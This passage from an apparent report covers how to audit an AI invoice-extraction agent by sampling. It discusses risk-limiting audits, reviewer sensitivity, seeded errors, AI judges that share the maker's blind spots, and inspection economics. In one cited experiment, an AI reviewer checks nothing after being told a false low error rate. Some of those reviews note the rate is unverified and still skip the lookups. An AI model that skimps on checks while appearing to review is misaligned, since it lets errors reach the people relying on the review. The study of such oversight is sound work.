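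Suppose 20 records have this new fault and none has a high risk score. A reviewer who checks only the 50 riskiest records will not find it. If she checks the 40 riskiest and draws the other ten at random from the remaining 960, she has a 19% chance of finding it. If the fault recurs in every weekly batch, her chance of finding it within ten weeks is 88%. Drawing 25 at random instead of ten would raise her chance in a single week to 41%.

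The right split depends on how well the client understands the agent's errors. A new model or supplier is a good reason to make more of the checks random. The floor also has to be large enough to give low-scoring records a reasonable chance of being checked. Pinterest's simulation uses a constant of one millionth, which keeps the formula valid but would almost never bring such a record into a sample of 50.

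### Omissions and the discarded pile

A floor covers only the outputs that exist, so it can't reveal invoices that the agent skipped. Lawyers face a similar problem in large lawsuits, where software sorts documents into a pile for them to read and a pile to discard. An *elusion test* draws a random sample from the discarded pile to estimate how many relevant documents the software missed.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that reading the selected pile, however thoroughly, can't provide this assurance. Two collections could be identical except that every discarded document is irrelevant in one and relevant in the other. A lawyer who reads only the selected documents would see the same thing in both cases, so she can't rule out that all the discarded documents are relevant.

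In one worked example, a filter selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences and discards the other 70,000. A reviewer checks 300 of the discarded sentences at random and finds none relevant. She can be 97.5% confident that the filter missed at most 853 relevant sentences. The limit would have been 1,287 if she had found one and 1,668 if she had found two.

Whether 853 is a lot depends on how many relevant sentences the filter found. The reviewer also checks 500 of the selected sentences and finds 100 relevant, so the selected pile contains at least 4,983 relevant sentences, again with 97.5% confidence. The filter's *recall*, the share of all relevant sentences that it selected, is then at least 4,983/(4,983 + 853), or about 85%, with 95% confidence because both limits must hold. If the selected pile had contained only 853 relevant sentences, the lower limit on recall would have been 50% with the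 same clean elusion test.

Choosing more cleverly which discarded documents to check can't reduce the work by much. Suppose a lawyer wants to rule out 700 or more relevant documents among 70,000 discarded ones, with at most a 5% chance of doing so wrongly. A random sample of about 300 is enough if it contains no relevant documents. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any method that gives this guarantee, and succeeds at least 95% of the time when nothing is missing, has to check at least 90 documents on average, even if it chooses each one based on earlier results. The guarantee has to hold wherever the missed documents are, including among those that a risk score would rate as safe.

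The invoice agent may have a discarded pile too. Suppose it received 1,400 email attachments, turned 1,000 into records and set aside 400 as advertisements or duplicates. If 30 of those 400 are really invoices, a random check of 50 has about a 98% chance of finding at least one. But it can't find an invoice that never reached the agent, which would show up only on the supplier's own list.

### Why repeated looks cause trouble

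So far the reviewer has chosen the number of checks in advance. In practice she may want to stop early if the work looks good, or continue if the result is unclear. With ordinary tests, choosing when to stop based on the results can seriously weaken the assurance.

Suppose the client wants to reject batches with an error rate of 5% or more. Three standard plans would each wrongly accept a large batch with an error rate of exactly 5% no more than 5% of the time: no errors in 59 records, at most one in 93, or at most two in 124. That limit holds only if the reviewer picks one plan and uses it alone. If the reviewer tries the first plan, finds an error, extends the sample to 93, finds another, and extends it to 124, the same batch has three chances to pass, and it passes about 9% of the time. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026)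 states that someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value after every observation is certain to reach a false positive eventually.

### How a risk-limiting election audit works

A *risk-limiting audit* is a sound way for election officials to decide when to stop sampling. They compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the announced result until they either have strong evidence for that result or move to a full hand count. *Auditing Indian Elections* (2019) describes how BRAVO, a widely used method by Lindeman, Stark and Yates, would apply in India.

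The officials first choose a *risk limit*, say 5%. This is the largest chance they will accept of stopping before a full count when a full count would change the outcome. They also need a ballot manifest, a list of where all the paper ballots are, so that they can sample from all of them.

Suppose officials announce that one of two candidates won with 60% of the vote. To check the result, they start with a score of 1 and draw ballots at random. Each ballot for the announced winner multiplies the score by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. They stop and confirm the result once the score reaches 1 divided by the risk limit, which is 20 for a 5% limit. If the score doesn't reach 20, they count all the ballots by hand. With several losing candidates, they keep a separate score for the winner against each one, and all of the scores have to reach the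 threshold.

If the announced shares are right, the audit needs about 150 ballots on average. With a 52% to 48% split, it needs about 3,800, because each ballot provides much less evidence of who won.

The score works like a gambler's money in a series of fair bets. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) identifies a tie as the wrong outcome that is hardest to distinguish from the announced one. If the election was really a tie, each ballot multiplies the score by 1.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, so on average the score doesn't grow. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, she could stop at $20 and end up with more than $1 on average. This limit covers every stopping point at once, so the officials can check the score after each ballot without increasing the risk of accepting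 a wrong outcome.

Officials often draw ballots in large rounds instead of one at a time. According to *PROVIDENCE* (2022), MINERVA, a method designed for large first rounds, is proven to meet its risk limit when officials fix the schedule of rounds before drawing any ballots. *PROVIDENCE* presents a more flexible round-by-round method, which the Rhode Island Board of Elections has used in an audit. *RiLACS* (2021) instead bases risk-limiting audits on *confidence sequences*, which are confidence intervals that remain valid however often auditors check them.

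### Stopping early with invoices

The reviewer can use the same kind of bet to test whether a large batch has an error rate below 5%. Suppose she bets that the true rate is 1%. Each sound record multiplies her score by 0.99/0.95, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or one fifth. The score reaches 20 after 73 sound records in a row, compared with 59 for a fixed sample. In exchange for the 14 extra checks, she can continue the test after an error. One error adds 39 to the number of sound records she needs. If she bet on an error rate of zero instead, she would need only 59 sound records, but the first wrong one would reduce her score to zero permanently.

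Zhou and colleagues let the reviewer choose where to look next as well as when to stop. People often test AI systems this way, looking for similar cases after they see a mistake and trying to find a pattern. Zhou and colleagues test the claim that the system performs acceptably in every group that makes up at least, say, 5% of its inputs, because a sample chosen this way can't give the average error rate. If the claim is true, the reviewer's bets aren't profitable on average, whichever groups she chooses. She can follow any hunch, as long as she samples at random within the group she has chosen.

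For example, suppose the claim is that at least 95% of every large supplier's records are correct, and the reviewer bets that the rate for one of these suppliers is only 75%. Each error multiplies her score by 0.25/0.05, or 5, and each correct record multiplies it by 0.75/0.95, or about 0.79. Three errors in ten records raise the score to about 24, enough to reject the claim at a 5% risk limit.

Zhou and colleagues tried the method on an AI system that extracted facts about patients' circumstances, such as their housing, from 81 clinical notes. Its output matched the human annotations 88% of the time overall, above the 83% threshold they set, but agreement across its 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%. An automated auditor that learned from each result concentrated on the weaker categories, with no prior information about which they were. In a separate simulation, an auditor given the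 location of the weakness in advance needed only 15 to 25 observations to detect it.

A system takes longer to pass such an audit than to fail it, and a pass is weaker evidence. The reviewer can reject the claim at any time, but she has to set a budget of checks before she can start to conclude that her search has failed. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reach that conclusion any earlier. Even then, the system has passed only this particular search. In their simulations, weaker auditors that followed a fixed plan often passed systems with a real weakness because they didn't check the weak area enough. A pass would show that the system has no large weak group only if the auditor's strategy were certain to find one eventually, and a reviewer with 50 checks and a few guesses about where to look can't guarantee that.

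## When the checker misses errors

The earlier calculations mostly assume that the reviewer recognises every wrong record she checks. Suppose she recognises only 70% of them. If a share p of the records is wrong and her sensitivity is s, she finds an error in each check with probability ps, and at least one error in n checks with probability 1 − (1 − ps)^n. At an error rate of 2%, her chance of finding at least one error in 50 checks falls from 64% to 51%.

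Finding no errors in a sample also gives less assurance, because the checker may have missed some. The upper bound on the error rate must be divided by the share of errors the checker catches, which raises the bound from 5.8% to 8.3%.

| Sensitivity | Chance that 50 checks find an error | Checks for a 95% chance | 95% upper bound after 50 clean checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64% | 149 | 5.8% |
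| 90% | 60% | 165 | 6.5% |
| 70% | 51% | 213 | 8.3% |
| 50% | 39% | 299 | 11.6% |
| 30% | 26% | 498 | 19.4% |

(The first two columns of results assume an error rate of 2% in a large batch.)

More checks can make up for low sensitivity if the client only wants to know whether the batch is bad, but not if the client wants every error found. If a batch contains 20 errors, a checker who catches 70% of errors has less than one chance in 1,000 of finding them all, even after reviewing every item.

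The 70% is also an average over different kinds of error. A reviewer might catch every misread amount but never notice a swapped day and month. Checking more records would not help her find the swapped dates.

### False alarms and the estimated error rate

A reviewer can also call a sound record wrong. Suppose she does this with 2% of the sound records she checks. If she reads the whole batch, she will flag about 14 of the 20 wrong records and about 20 of the 980 sound ones. She will then report an error rate of about 3.4%, when the true rate is 2%. When errors are rare, a reviewer can miss many of them, rarely flag a sound record, and still report too high a rate.

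Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, for medical screening tests. Let a be the share of outputs that the checker flags and f the share of sound outputs that she flags by mistake. The flags consist of real errors that she caught and false alarms, so a = ps + (1 − p)f. Solving for p gives the corrected error rate:

p = (a − f)/(s − f)

For the invoices, this is (0.0336 − 0.02)/(0.70 − 0.02), or 2%.

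The correction works badly on small samples. If the reviewer checks 50 records and flags none, the correction gives an error rate of −2.9%. One flag gives 0%, two give 2.9% and three give 5.9%. The correction also requires an accurate value for f, her false-alarm rate. If f were really 1%, the same 3.4% flag rate would imply that 3.4% of records contain errors, and if f were 3%, only 0.5%.

It is usually better to have someone confirm each flag against the invoice. There are few flags, so this takes little time, and it leaves only the misses to correct for. Dividing the confirmed error rate of 1.4% by the sensitivity of 0.7 again gives 2%. Confirming flags also helps keep good batches from being rejected. If the client rejected a batch on any flag, a 2% false-alarm rate would lead it to reject a perfect batch about 64% of the time, as often as it would reject a batch with 20 errors if the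 reviewer were perfect.

### People overlook rare errors

Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

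Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Over nine months, researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When they read the same 100 cases in one sitting, where half had cancer, they missed only 12% (WBUR, 2011). Wolfe, who worked on the study, warned against reading the 30% as the hospital's actual miss rate and said the important result was the difference between the two figures.

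People can be much worse at spotting extremely rare targets. In a smartphone game about airport security, players spotted 92% of the banned items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals were affected about as much as novices. Small studies tended to find larger effects, so the published estimates may be too large, but the direction of the effect was very consistent. Most of the studies used target rates of 2% to 5%, a range that includes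 the 2% error rate in the running example.

The cause of the misses is less clear. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many of them to hasty responses, which people could correct if the experiment let them. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

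These are mostly studies of people searching images, and a reviewer who compares an invoice with a record field by field has a more definite procedure to follow. Her miss rate could be much lower than a radiologist's, but she will probably also pay less attention after hundreds of correct records. If so, when the agent improves, a sample will tend to contain fewer errors and she will miss a larger share of them. Suppose the error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%. The chance that a perfect reviewer finds at least one error in 50 records falls from 64% to 22%. If the rarity of errors also makes the reviewer miss half of them, the chance falls to 12%.

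Adding reviewers may not help either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. A majority is right less often than a single voter if each voter is right less than half the time. In the less extreme conditions, voting did reduce misses.

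### Reviewers who trust the maker

A reviewer may also look less carefully because she trusts the work. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time. A third group, given GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it, took 26.2 minutes and was right 60% of the time.

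That looks like over-reliance, but the experiment didn't measure how much anyone checked. As Lijo points out, people who knew exactly how unreliable the model was might also have checked little, since a wrong answer in an experiment has little consequence for them. There is still little direct evidence on how many errors people miss in AI work. The code review studies by He and colleagues and by Bodkin and colleagues, for instance, count approvals and comments but not missed errors.

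Lijo ran a more direct test on an AI reviewer. Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, checked short briefs that a smaller Claude model had drafted. Each brief gave nine figures, the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, from filings made after the models' training data were collected. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some drafts, such as a number from the wrong period or one with two digits swapped. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered every figure. Its instructions were to assume that each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error wasted 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

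In the main comparison, 12 of the 40 drafts (30%) contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it caught all 12. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it made an average of 7.2 fewer lookups per draft and none at all for 29 of the drafts. Nine wrong figures got through, leaving errors in 22.5% of the briefs. In this report's terms, understating the maker's error rate cut the checker's sensitivity from 100% to 25%.

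The reviewing model missed the wrong figure because it didn't look up the lines that would have exposed it. Across all versions of the test, it looked up such a line 20 times and corrected the figure every time. Warning the model to treat the claimed track record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, it remarked that the 3% was unverified and then checked nothing.

The experiment tested one model and no people, and a human reviewer given the same false information might react less sharply. The reviewer's instructions also set explicit costs that made it sensible not to check at a 3% error rate, so in a way it did as it was told. Still, companies do give AI reviewers instructions like these, and the result suggests leaving the drafter's track record out of them. In a separate test, when Lijo told the reviewer nothing about the drafter, it checked every line of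 all 20 drafts. Lijo also cites a study of AI code review by Alexopoulos and colleagues, in which removing misleading background information restored detection but warning against it did not. A client can also require a minimum number of lookups.

### Planting known errors

The client can measure a reviewer's sensitivity by mixing known errors, called *seeded errors*, in with the real outputs. Many countries require this in airport baggage screening, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes. Software projects a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag, and notifies the screener afterwards if they spot it. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take extra training.

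For the invoices, the client could copy 20 correct records, put an error in each copy and mix these "seeds" in with the records to be checked. If the reviewer finds 14 of the 20, her estimated sensitivity is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 88%. If she finds 70 of 100, the interval narrows to 60% to 79%. Most clients will therefore need to pool seeds from many batches to get a precise estimate. They also need a reliable list of the seeds, so that nobody pays a fake invoice.

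Seeded errors can raise a checker's sensitivity as well as measure it, because they make errors less rare. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. The students found more of the real Ts when the experimenters mixed in displays that contained a T and told them afterwards where it was. They also took longer before deciding there was no T, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

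Epping and colleagues found a similar effect among 290 people who labelled blood cells in online contests. A third of the images had known answers, and people learned after each of these whether they had been right. In the other images, 20% of the cells were cancerous. When the share of cancerous cells among the images with known answers was increased from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms. For invoices this is probably a good trade, because someone can check the flagged ones.

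Another remedy in the same experiment worked even better. Some of the labellers gave a probability that each cell was cancerous, instead of a yes or no. Epping and colleagues used the images with known answers to correct each person's probabilities, averaged nine people's answers and then corrected the average too. When 20% of the known images were cancerous, this method missed about 9% of cancers and falsely flagged 3% of normal cells, whereas averaging nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of cancers. Correcting only the individual probabilities made the misses worse, because people's answers were still biased in the same direction when averaged.

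The main weakness of seeds is that they have to resemble the real errors. In another of Becker and colleagues' experiments, students looked for both Ts and Os, and the extra displays helped mainly with the letter that appeared in them more often. Seeds that are too easy also make the reviewer look better than she is. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89% of planted figures taken from the wrong company, which left a visible duplicate in the brief, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds of planted error. A client should base seeds on errors from earlier batches, and shouldn't assume the measured sensitivity applies to kinds of error nobody has seen yet.

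### Checking the passed work again

Seeded errors only imitate real ones, so it is also worth rechecking some of the work that a reviewer has passed. US federal rules require laboratories that examine cervical smears for signs of cancer to do this. A second, more senior person must rescreen at least 10% of the smears that the first screener called negative, including some chosen at random and some from high-risk patients.

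Rechecking 10% of the records that the first reviewer passed catches few of the errors she missed. Suppose she reads all 1,000 records, finds 14 of the 20 errors and passes the other 986 records, which include six errors. A second reviewer with the same 70% sensitivity rechecks 99 of these. The second reviewer has a 7% chance of catching each remaining error and about a 35% chance of catching at least one of the six. The problem of rare errors is also worse for the second reviewer, because only 0.6% of the records left to sample are wrong.

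The recheck is more useful for monitoring a reviewer over time. In 50 such batches, the second reviewer would find about 21 missed errors, enough to show what kinds of error the first reviewer overlooks. Measuring sensitivity takes much less work with seeds, because 20 seeds give 20 chances to see a miss, while 99 rechecked records give fewer than one on average. But only the recheck can show that the reviewer misses kinds of error that the client didn't think to plant.

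If the second reviewer rechecks everything, the benefit depends on whether the two reviewers miss the same errors. Two reviewers who each catch 70% of errors will together catch 91% if their misses are independent, but only 70% if they miss the same ones. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on paired searchers as inconclusive. One study found that a second person reduced the tendency to miss rare targets, and another found that it didn't.

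### Reviewers with a reason to pass bad work

Some reviewers see an error and pass the work anyway. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment with 473 plants that tested an alternative. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians then visited randomly chosen plants to repeat about a fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

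Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Because the new system changed several things at once, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the back-checks and how much from the pay.

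AI work can create the same conflict of interest. A manager with a target for the number of records processed has a reason to pass doubtful ones, and so does a supplier that checks its own agent's output. In *Merged, Not Measured*, the person who started the coding agent was usually the one who accepted its work. The client should choose and pay the reviewer separately and have someone else repeat some of the checks.

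### Combining an AI judge with human checks

An AI judge can look at all 1,000 records while the human reviewer checks 50. The judge's error count may be badly off, but the human checks can correct it. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) uses a formula that starts with the AI's prediction for every item. For each item a human also checked, it adds the difference between the human's answer and the AI's prediction, divided by the item's chance of being selected for human checking. On average, the result matches what the human would have found by checking everything, even if the AI is bad at the task. A better AI mainly makes the estimate more precise.

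Suppose the judge flags 18 of the 20 wrong records and 49 (5%) of the sound ones, for a total of 67 flags. The reviewer draws 50 records at random, so each stands for 20. If she finds two false alarms and no missed errors among them, the corrected estimate is 67 − 2 × 20 = 27 wrong records. Over many samples, the estimates would average 67 − 49 + 2 = 20, the true total.

Used this way, though, the judge makes the estimated error rate less precise. It is wrong about 51 records, while the batch contains only 20 errors, so the correction is noisier than a plain count of errors in the reviewer's sample, and the standard error rises from 1.9 to 3.0 percentage points. In past batches, about 27% of flagged records (18 of 67) would turn out to be wrong, so the formula should start with 0.27 for a flagged record instead of 1, and with 0.002 for an unflagged one. The standard error then falls to 1.7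 points.

Wang and Li found the same problem and the same solution. They tested three AI models on three collections of texts that people had already labelled. Putting the AI's labels directly into the formula sometimes gave larger errors than using the human labels alone. When they used the human labels to learn how far to trust the AI, and used its stated probabilities rather than only its top choice, the combined method did better than human labels alone in all nine comparisons.

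How many human checks does a client still need? Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for this, which can be written as

1/n\* = R²/N + (1 − R²)/n

Here N is the number of outputs that the AI judge rates, and n is the number that humans also rate. R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the AI's ratings predict, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The result, n\*, is the number of human ratings that would give the same precision without the AI judge.

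Suppose a client wants the precision of n\* = 200 human ratings, and R² is 0.70. The client could get it with 65 human ratings and 2,000 AI ratings, or with 100 human ratings and 400 AI ratings. However many AI ratings the client uses, it still needs at least n\*(1 − R²) human ratings, which is 60 here. At an R² of 0.1, that minimum rises to 180, so the AI saves at most 20 human ratings.

An R² of 0.70 is hard to reach when errors are rare. At a 2% error rate, the judge that catches 90% of the errors and falsely flags 5% of the sound records has an R² of only about 0.23, which makes the reviewer's 50 checks worth about 64. To reach 0.70, the judge would have to cut its false alarms to about 0.5%, and the 50 checks would then be worth about 150. Even with a 5% false-alarm rate, the judge is still very useful for finding errors. If the reviewer checks 40 of the 67 records it flags, she will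 find about 11 errors on average, compared with one in a random sample of 50.

Kim also considers concentrating human checks on the kinds of output that the AI judges badly. If R² is 0.8 for half of 1,000 outputs and 0.3 for the other half, matching the precision of 200 human ratings takes 33 ratings in the better half and 61 in the worse half. That total of 94 is only slightly below the roughly 102 needed at a uniform rate. The largest saving in Kim's examples was 12.9%, so a client with no good estimate of R² for each group loses little by sampling uniformly.

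The formula relies on an R² from a pilot study. If the pilot overstates how well the AI judge's ratings match the human ratings, the formula will set the number of human checks too low. The formula also treats the human ratings as correct. If the reviewer recognises only 70% of errors, the combined estimate will settle around 14 wrong records instead of 20, and a better AI judge will only make that wrong estimate look more precise. The client still has to measure the reviewer's sensitivity, using planted errors or rechecks, and correct for it.

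### When the judge and the maker share a blind spot

An AI judge is least useful for catching errors that it would have made itself. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that AI models often get the same items wrong, especially when they come from the same developer. Suppose the agent reads 3/4 as 4 March on 20 invoices from one supplier, when the date is 3 April. If the judge reads it the same way, it will approve all 20 records, probably with high confidence.

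*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) illustrates the value of checking cases the AI has passed. It simulates payment errors in SNAP, the US food assistance programme, including some types that the AI cannot detect. When staff reviewed only the cases the AI flagged, 21 jurisdictions met their target for payment errors, even if the AI caught every error of the types it could detect. When staff also gave unflagged cases an ordinary review, 27 did. The exact numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, but catching more of the detectable errors cannot help with the types the AI always misses.

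The reviewer's random sample is the protection against shared blind spots, and with 50 perfect checks it finds at least one of the 20 swapped dates about 64% of the time. The other 36% of the time, she checks none of the swapped dates, so she and the judge agree on every record she checks from the supplier with those errors. If they agree on everything else too, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero around the judge's own estimate, because the sample contains no disagreements. The client should instead treat the 50 agreements as a clean sample of the judge's work. The judge could then still be wrong about up to 5.8% of the records, or 8.3% if the reviewer's sensitivity is 70%.

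## Setting the checking rate and responding to errors found

So far the reviewer has been limited to 50 checks. A client who can choose the number has to compare what a check costs with what it saves.

### Checking everything or nothing

Suppose it takes 2 minutes to check a record, and an error that gets through takes someone 60 minutes to deal with later. If 20 of 1,000 records (2%) are wrong, a check saves 1.2 minutes on average, which is less than the 2 minutes it takes. The total time spent on checks and missed errors is 1,200 minutes with no checks, 1,240 with 50 checks, and 2,000 with 1,000 checks. If 5% of the records were wrong, each check would save 3 minutes on average, and the client should check them all. Checking saves time overall when the error rate is above 2/60, or 3.3%.

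The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a rule for deciding how much to inspect in his book *Out of the Crisis*. In the version in SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), k1 is the cost of inspecting one part and k2 is the cost of repairing the final product if a bad part gets into it. A buyer should inspect every part if the average share of bad parts is above k1/k2, and none if it is below. Inspecting only some of the parts costs more than the better of these two options, because every inspection has the same cost and the same average benefit.

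In one of Deming's examples, a company that made televisions tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. A bad circuit cost $30 to fix in a finished set, so testing every circuit would save money only if more than 1% were bad. Only 0.015% were, and the tests wasted almost $18 on every television. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for 25 cents, and a mistake cost $500 to correct later. One transaction in 1,000 was wrong, twice the break-even rate of 0.05%, so the store should have checked them all.

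The rule assumes that every missed error is discovered later and costs k2 to fix. That is reasonable for a television that won't switch on, but a client may never notice a payment to the wrong account. The rule also assumes that checks are perfect. A reviewer who catches only 70% of errors saves 70% as much per check, which raises the threshold for the invoices from 3.3% to 4.8%.

Clients can apply the rule separately to any group whose error rate they know. Suppose again that 100 of the invoices are handwritten and 900 are printed, with ten errors in each group. The error rate is 10% for handwritten invoices, which is above the line, and 1.1% for printed ones, which is below it. Checking only the handwritten invoices takes 200 minutes, and the ten missed errors add 600. The total of 800 minutes is much less than for checking all the invoices or none.

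Checking a longer piece of work can take hours. Lijo cites figures from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, in which an expert needed 404 minutes to do an average task and 109 minutes to review a draft of one. If a missed error wastes ten hours, reviewing every draft saves time only when more than 18% of the drafts are wrong.

### Why sampling still pays

Deming's rule requires a known, stable error rate. Deming (1975) argues in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* that a manufacturer can predict tomorrow's quality only if the process is in *statistical control*, meaning that its results vary at random around a steady level. He adds that this is not the natural state of a manufacturing process, and that people reach it by removing the causes of unusual variation one by one. SPC for Excel likewise cautions that "no inspection" still requires enough inspection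 to know that the supplier's process is in control.

Suppose nine batches in ten have an error rate of 2%, and one in ten has a fault that raises it to 10%. A client who knew only the average rate, 2.8%, would check nothing and lose an average of 1,680 minutes per batch to errors, because checking everything would take 2,000. But if the reviewer checks 50 records from each batch, and checks the rest only when she finds three or more errors, the average time spent on checking and errors falls to about 1,420 minutes.

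Sampling raises the total time for a usual batch from 1,200 minutes to about 1,310, but it more than makes up for this on faulty batches, where it cuts the total from 6,000 minutes to about 2,420. Its main benefit to the client is the chance to discover that a batch needs a full check, and the few errors found in the sample itself add a little to that. Sampling seems well suited to an AI agent whose developer can update it overnight.

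### Faster work that isn't cleaner

Under Deming's rule, the reviewer either checks an item or doesn't. With a long draft, she can also decide how long to look, and Lijo models that decision. A draft contains an error with probability q. If there is an error, the reviewer takes κ minutes on average to find it, and her chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). Repairing a found error takes R minutes, while a missed one takes up c minutes later.

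She should keep looking as long as another minute saves more than a minute. When she has looked for V minutes, the chance that the draft had an error and she hasn't found it yet is q·e^(−V/κ). In the next minute she has roughly a 1/κ chance of finding an error that is there, and finding it saves c − R minutes. The extra minute therefore breaks even when

q·e^(−V/κ) = κ/(c − R)

The right-hand side is Lijo's threshold, q†. If q is below it, checking is never worthwhile. If q is above it, the best checking time is κ·ln(q/q†), and the share of drafts that go out with an error is exactly q†, whatever the AI's initial error rate.

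In his example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, so the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if the AI gets 10% of them wrong, and about 4 minutes if it gets 2% wrong. In both cases 0.85% of the finished drafts are wrong, because she spends less time checking when the AI is better. That share falls only when the AI's own error rate drops below 0.85%, when she no longer checks the drafts at all.

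Making errors easier to find is one way to get cleaner work above the threshold. If the AI links every figure to its source and this halves κ, the threshold and the share of errors that get through also halve. This seems more useful to most clients than waiting for a slightly better model.

In the model, a reviewer who is unsure of the AI's error rate also does better to overestimate it than to underestimate it. If she thinks the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it really does, she saves about 12 minutes of work per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. If she thinks it makes ten times as many as it does, she loses only about 7 minutes. These figures apply when the true error rate is high enough that both the mistaken reviewer and a well-informed one would do some checking.

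### What the result depends on

Lijo makes five main assumptions. A draft has at most one error that matters, the chance of finding it follows the exponential curve above, and repaired drafts are sound. The reviewer knows the true error rate and minimises total time, including the time later lost to missed errors. She decides in advance how long to look and doesn't stop early if she finds an error.

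The last assumption matters only a little. If the reviewer stops at the first error, the share of wrong drafts that get through is 0.60% when the AI's error rate is 30% and 0.84% when it is 2%, so the finished work gets very slightly worse as the AI improves. Other detection curves also make the share vary with the error rate.

The assumption about total time is probably the weakest, because the person who checks a draft often isn't the one who loses time to its mistakes. If a missed error wastes 600 minutes but only 60 of them are the reviewer's, her own threshold is 5/50, or 10%, and she will let through far more errors than her employer would like.

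The exponential curve fits a long report or a code change better than an invoice. It implies that the search never quite ends, but a reviewer who has compared all ten fields of a record has nothing left to check. In Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer, nine lookups covered every figure. When he stated the true error rate, 96% of reviews used either no lookups or all nine. Deming's rule is the better guide for such short tasks.

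### Proving that checks are unnecessary

A client who wants to stop checking has to show that the error rate is below the threshold. Under the formula for a clean sample, the client would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.85%. The result applies only to the kind of task sampled.

This test is demanding, because even an AI with an error rate of 0.2%, less than a quarter of the threshold, would produce 352 clean drafts in a row only about half the time. If the reviewer catches only 70% of errors, she needs about 500 clean drafts rather than 352.

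The test is easier to pass when mistakes cost less or checks cost more. In Lijo's experiment, the client could skip the review if the error rate was below 4.5%, which takes about 67 error-free drafts to show. The AI that wrote the briefs made no errors of its own in 140 of them, so the client could have skipped the review. But the 140 briefs came from 20 sets of company filings, so they were not fully independent, and a new version of the model would need a new test.

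### Letting the results set the rate

Continuous sampling adjusts the amount of checking as work arrives, and the client does not need to know the error rate. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), from Bell Labs, describes Harold Dodge's original plan, CSP-1. The inspector checks every item until *i* in a row are sound, then checks only a randomly chosen fraction *f* of the items. When she finds a bad one, she returns to checking every item.

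If p is the error rate and the inspector is perfect, the long-run share of items she checks is

F = f/(f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

She repairs the errors she finds, so the share of wrong items that remains is p(1 − F). With i = 50 and f = 10%, the plan gives these results:

| Error rate before checking | Share checked | Error rate after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12% | 0.44% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.84% |
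| 2% | 23% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.4% |

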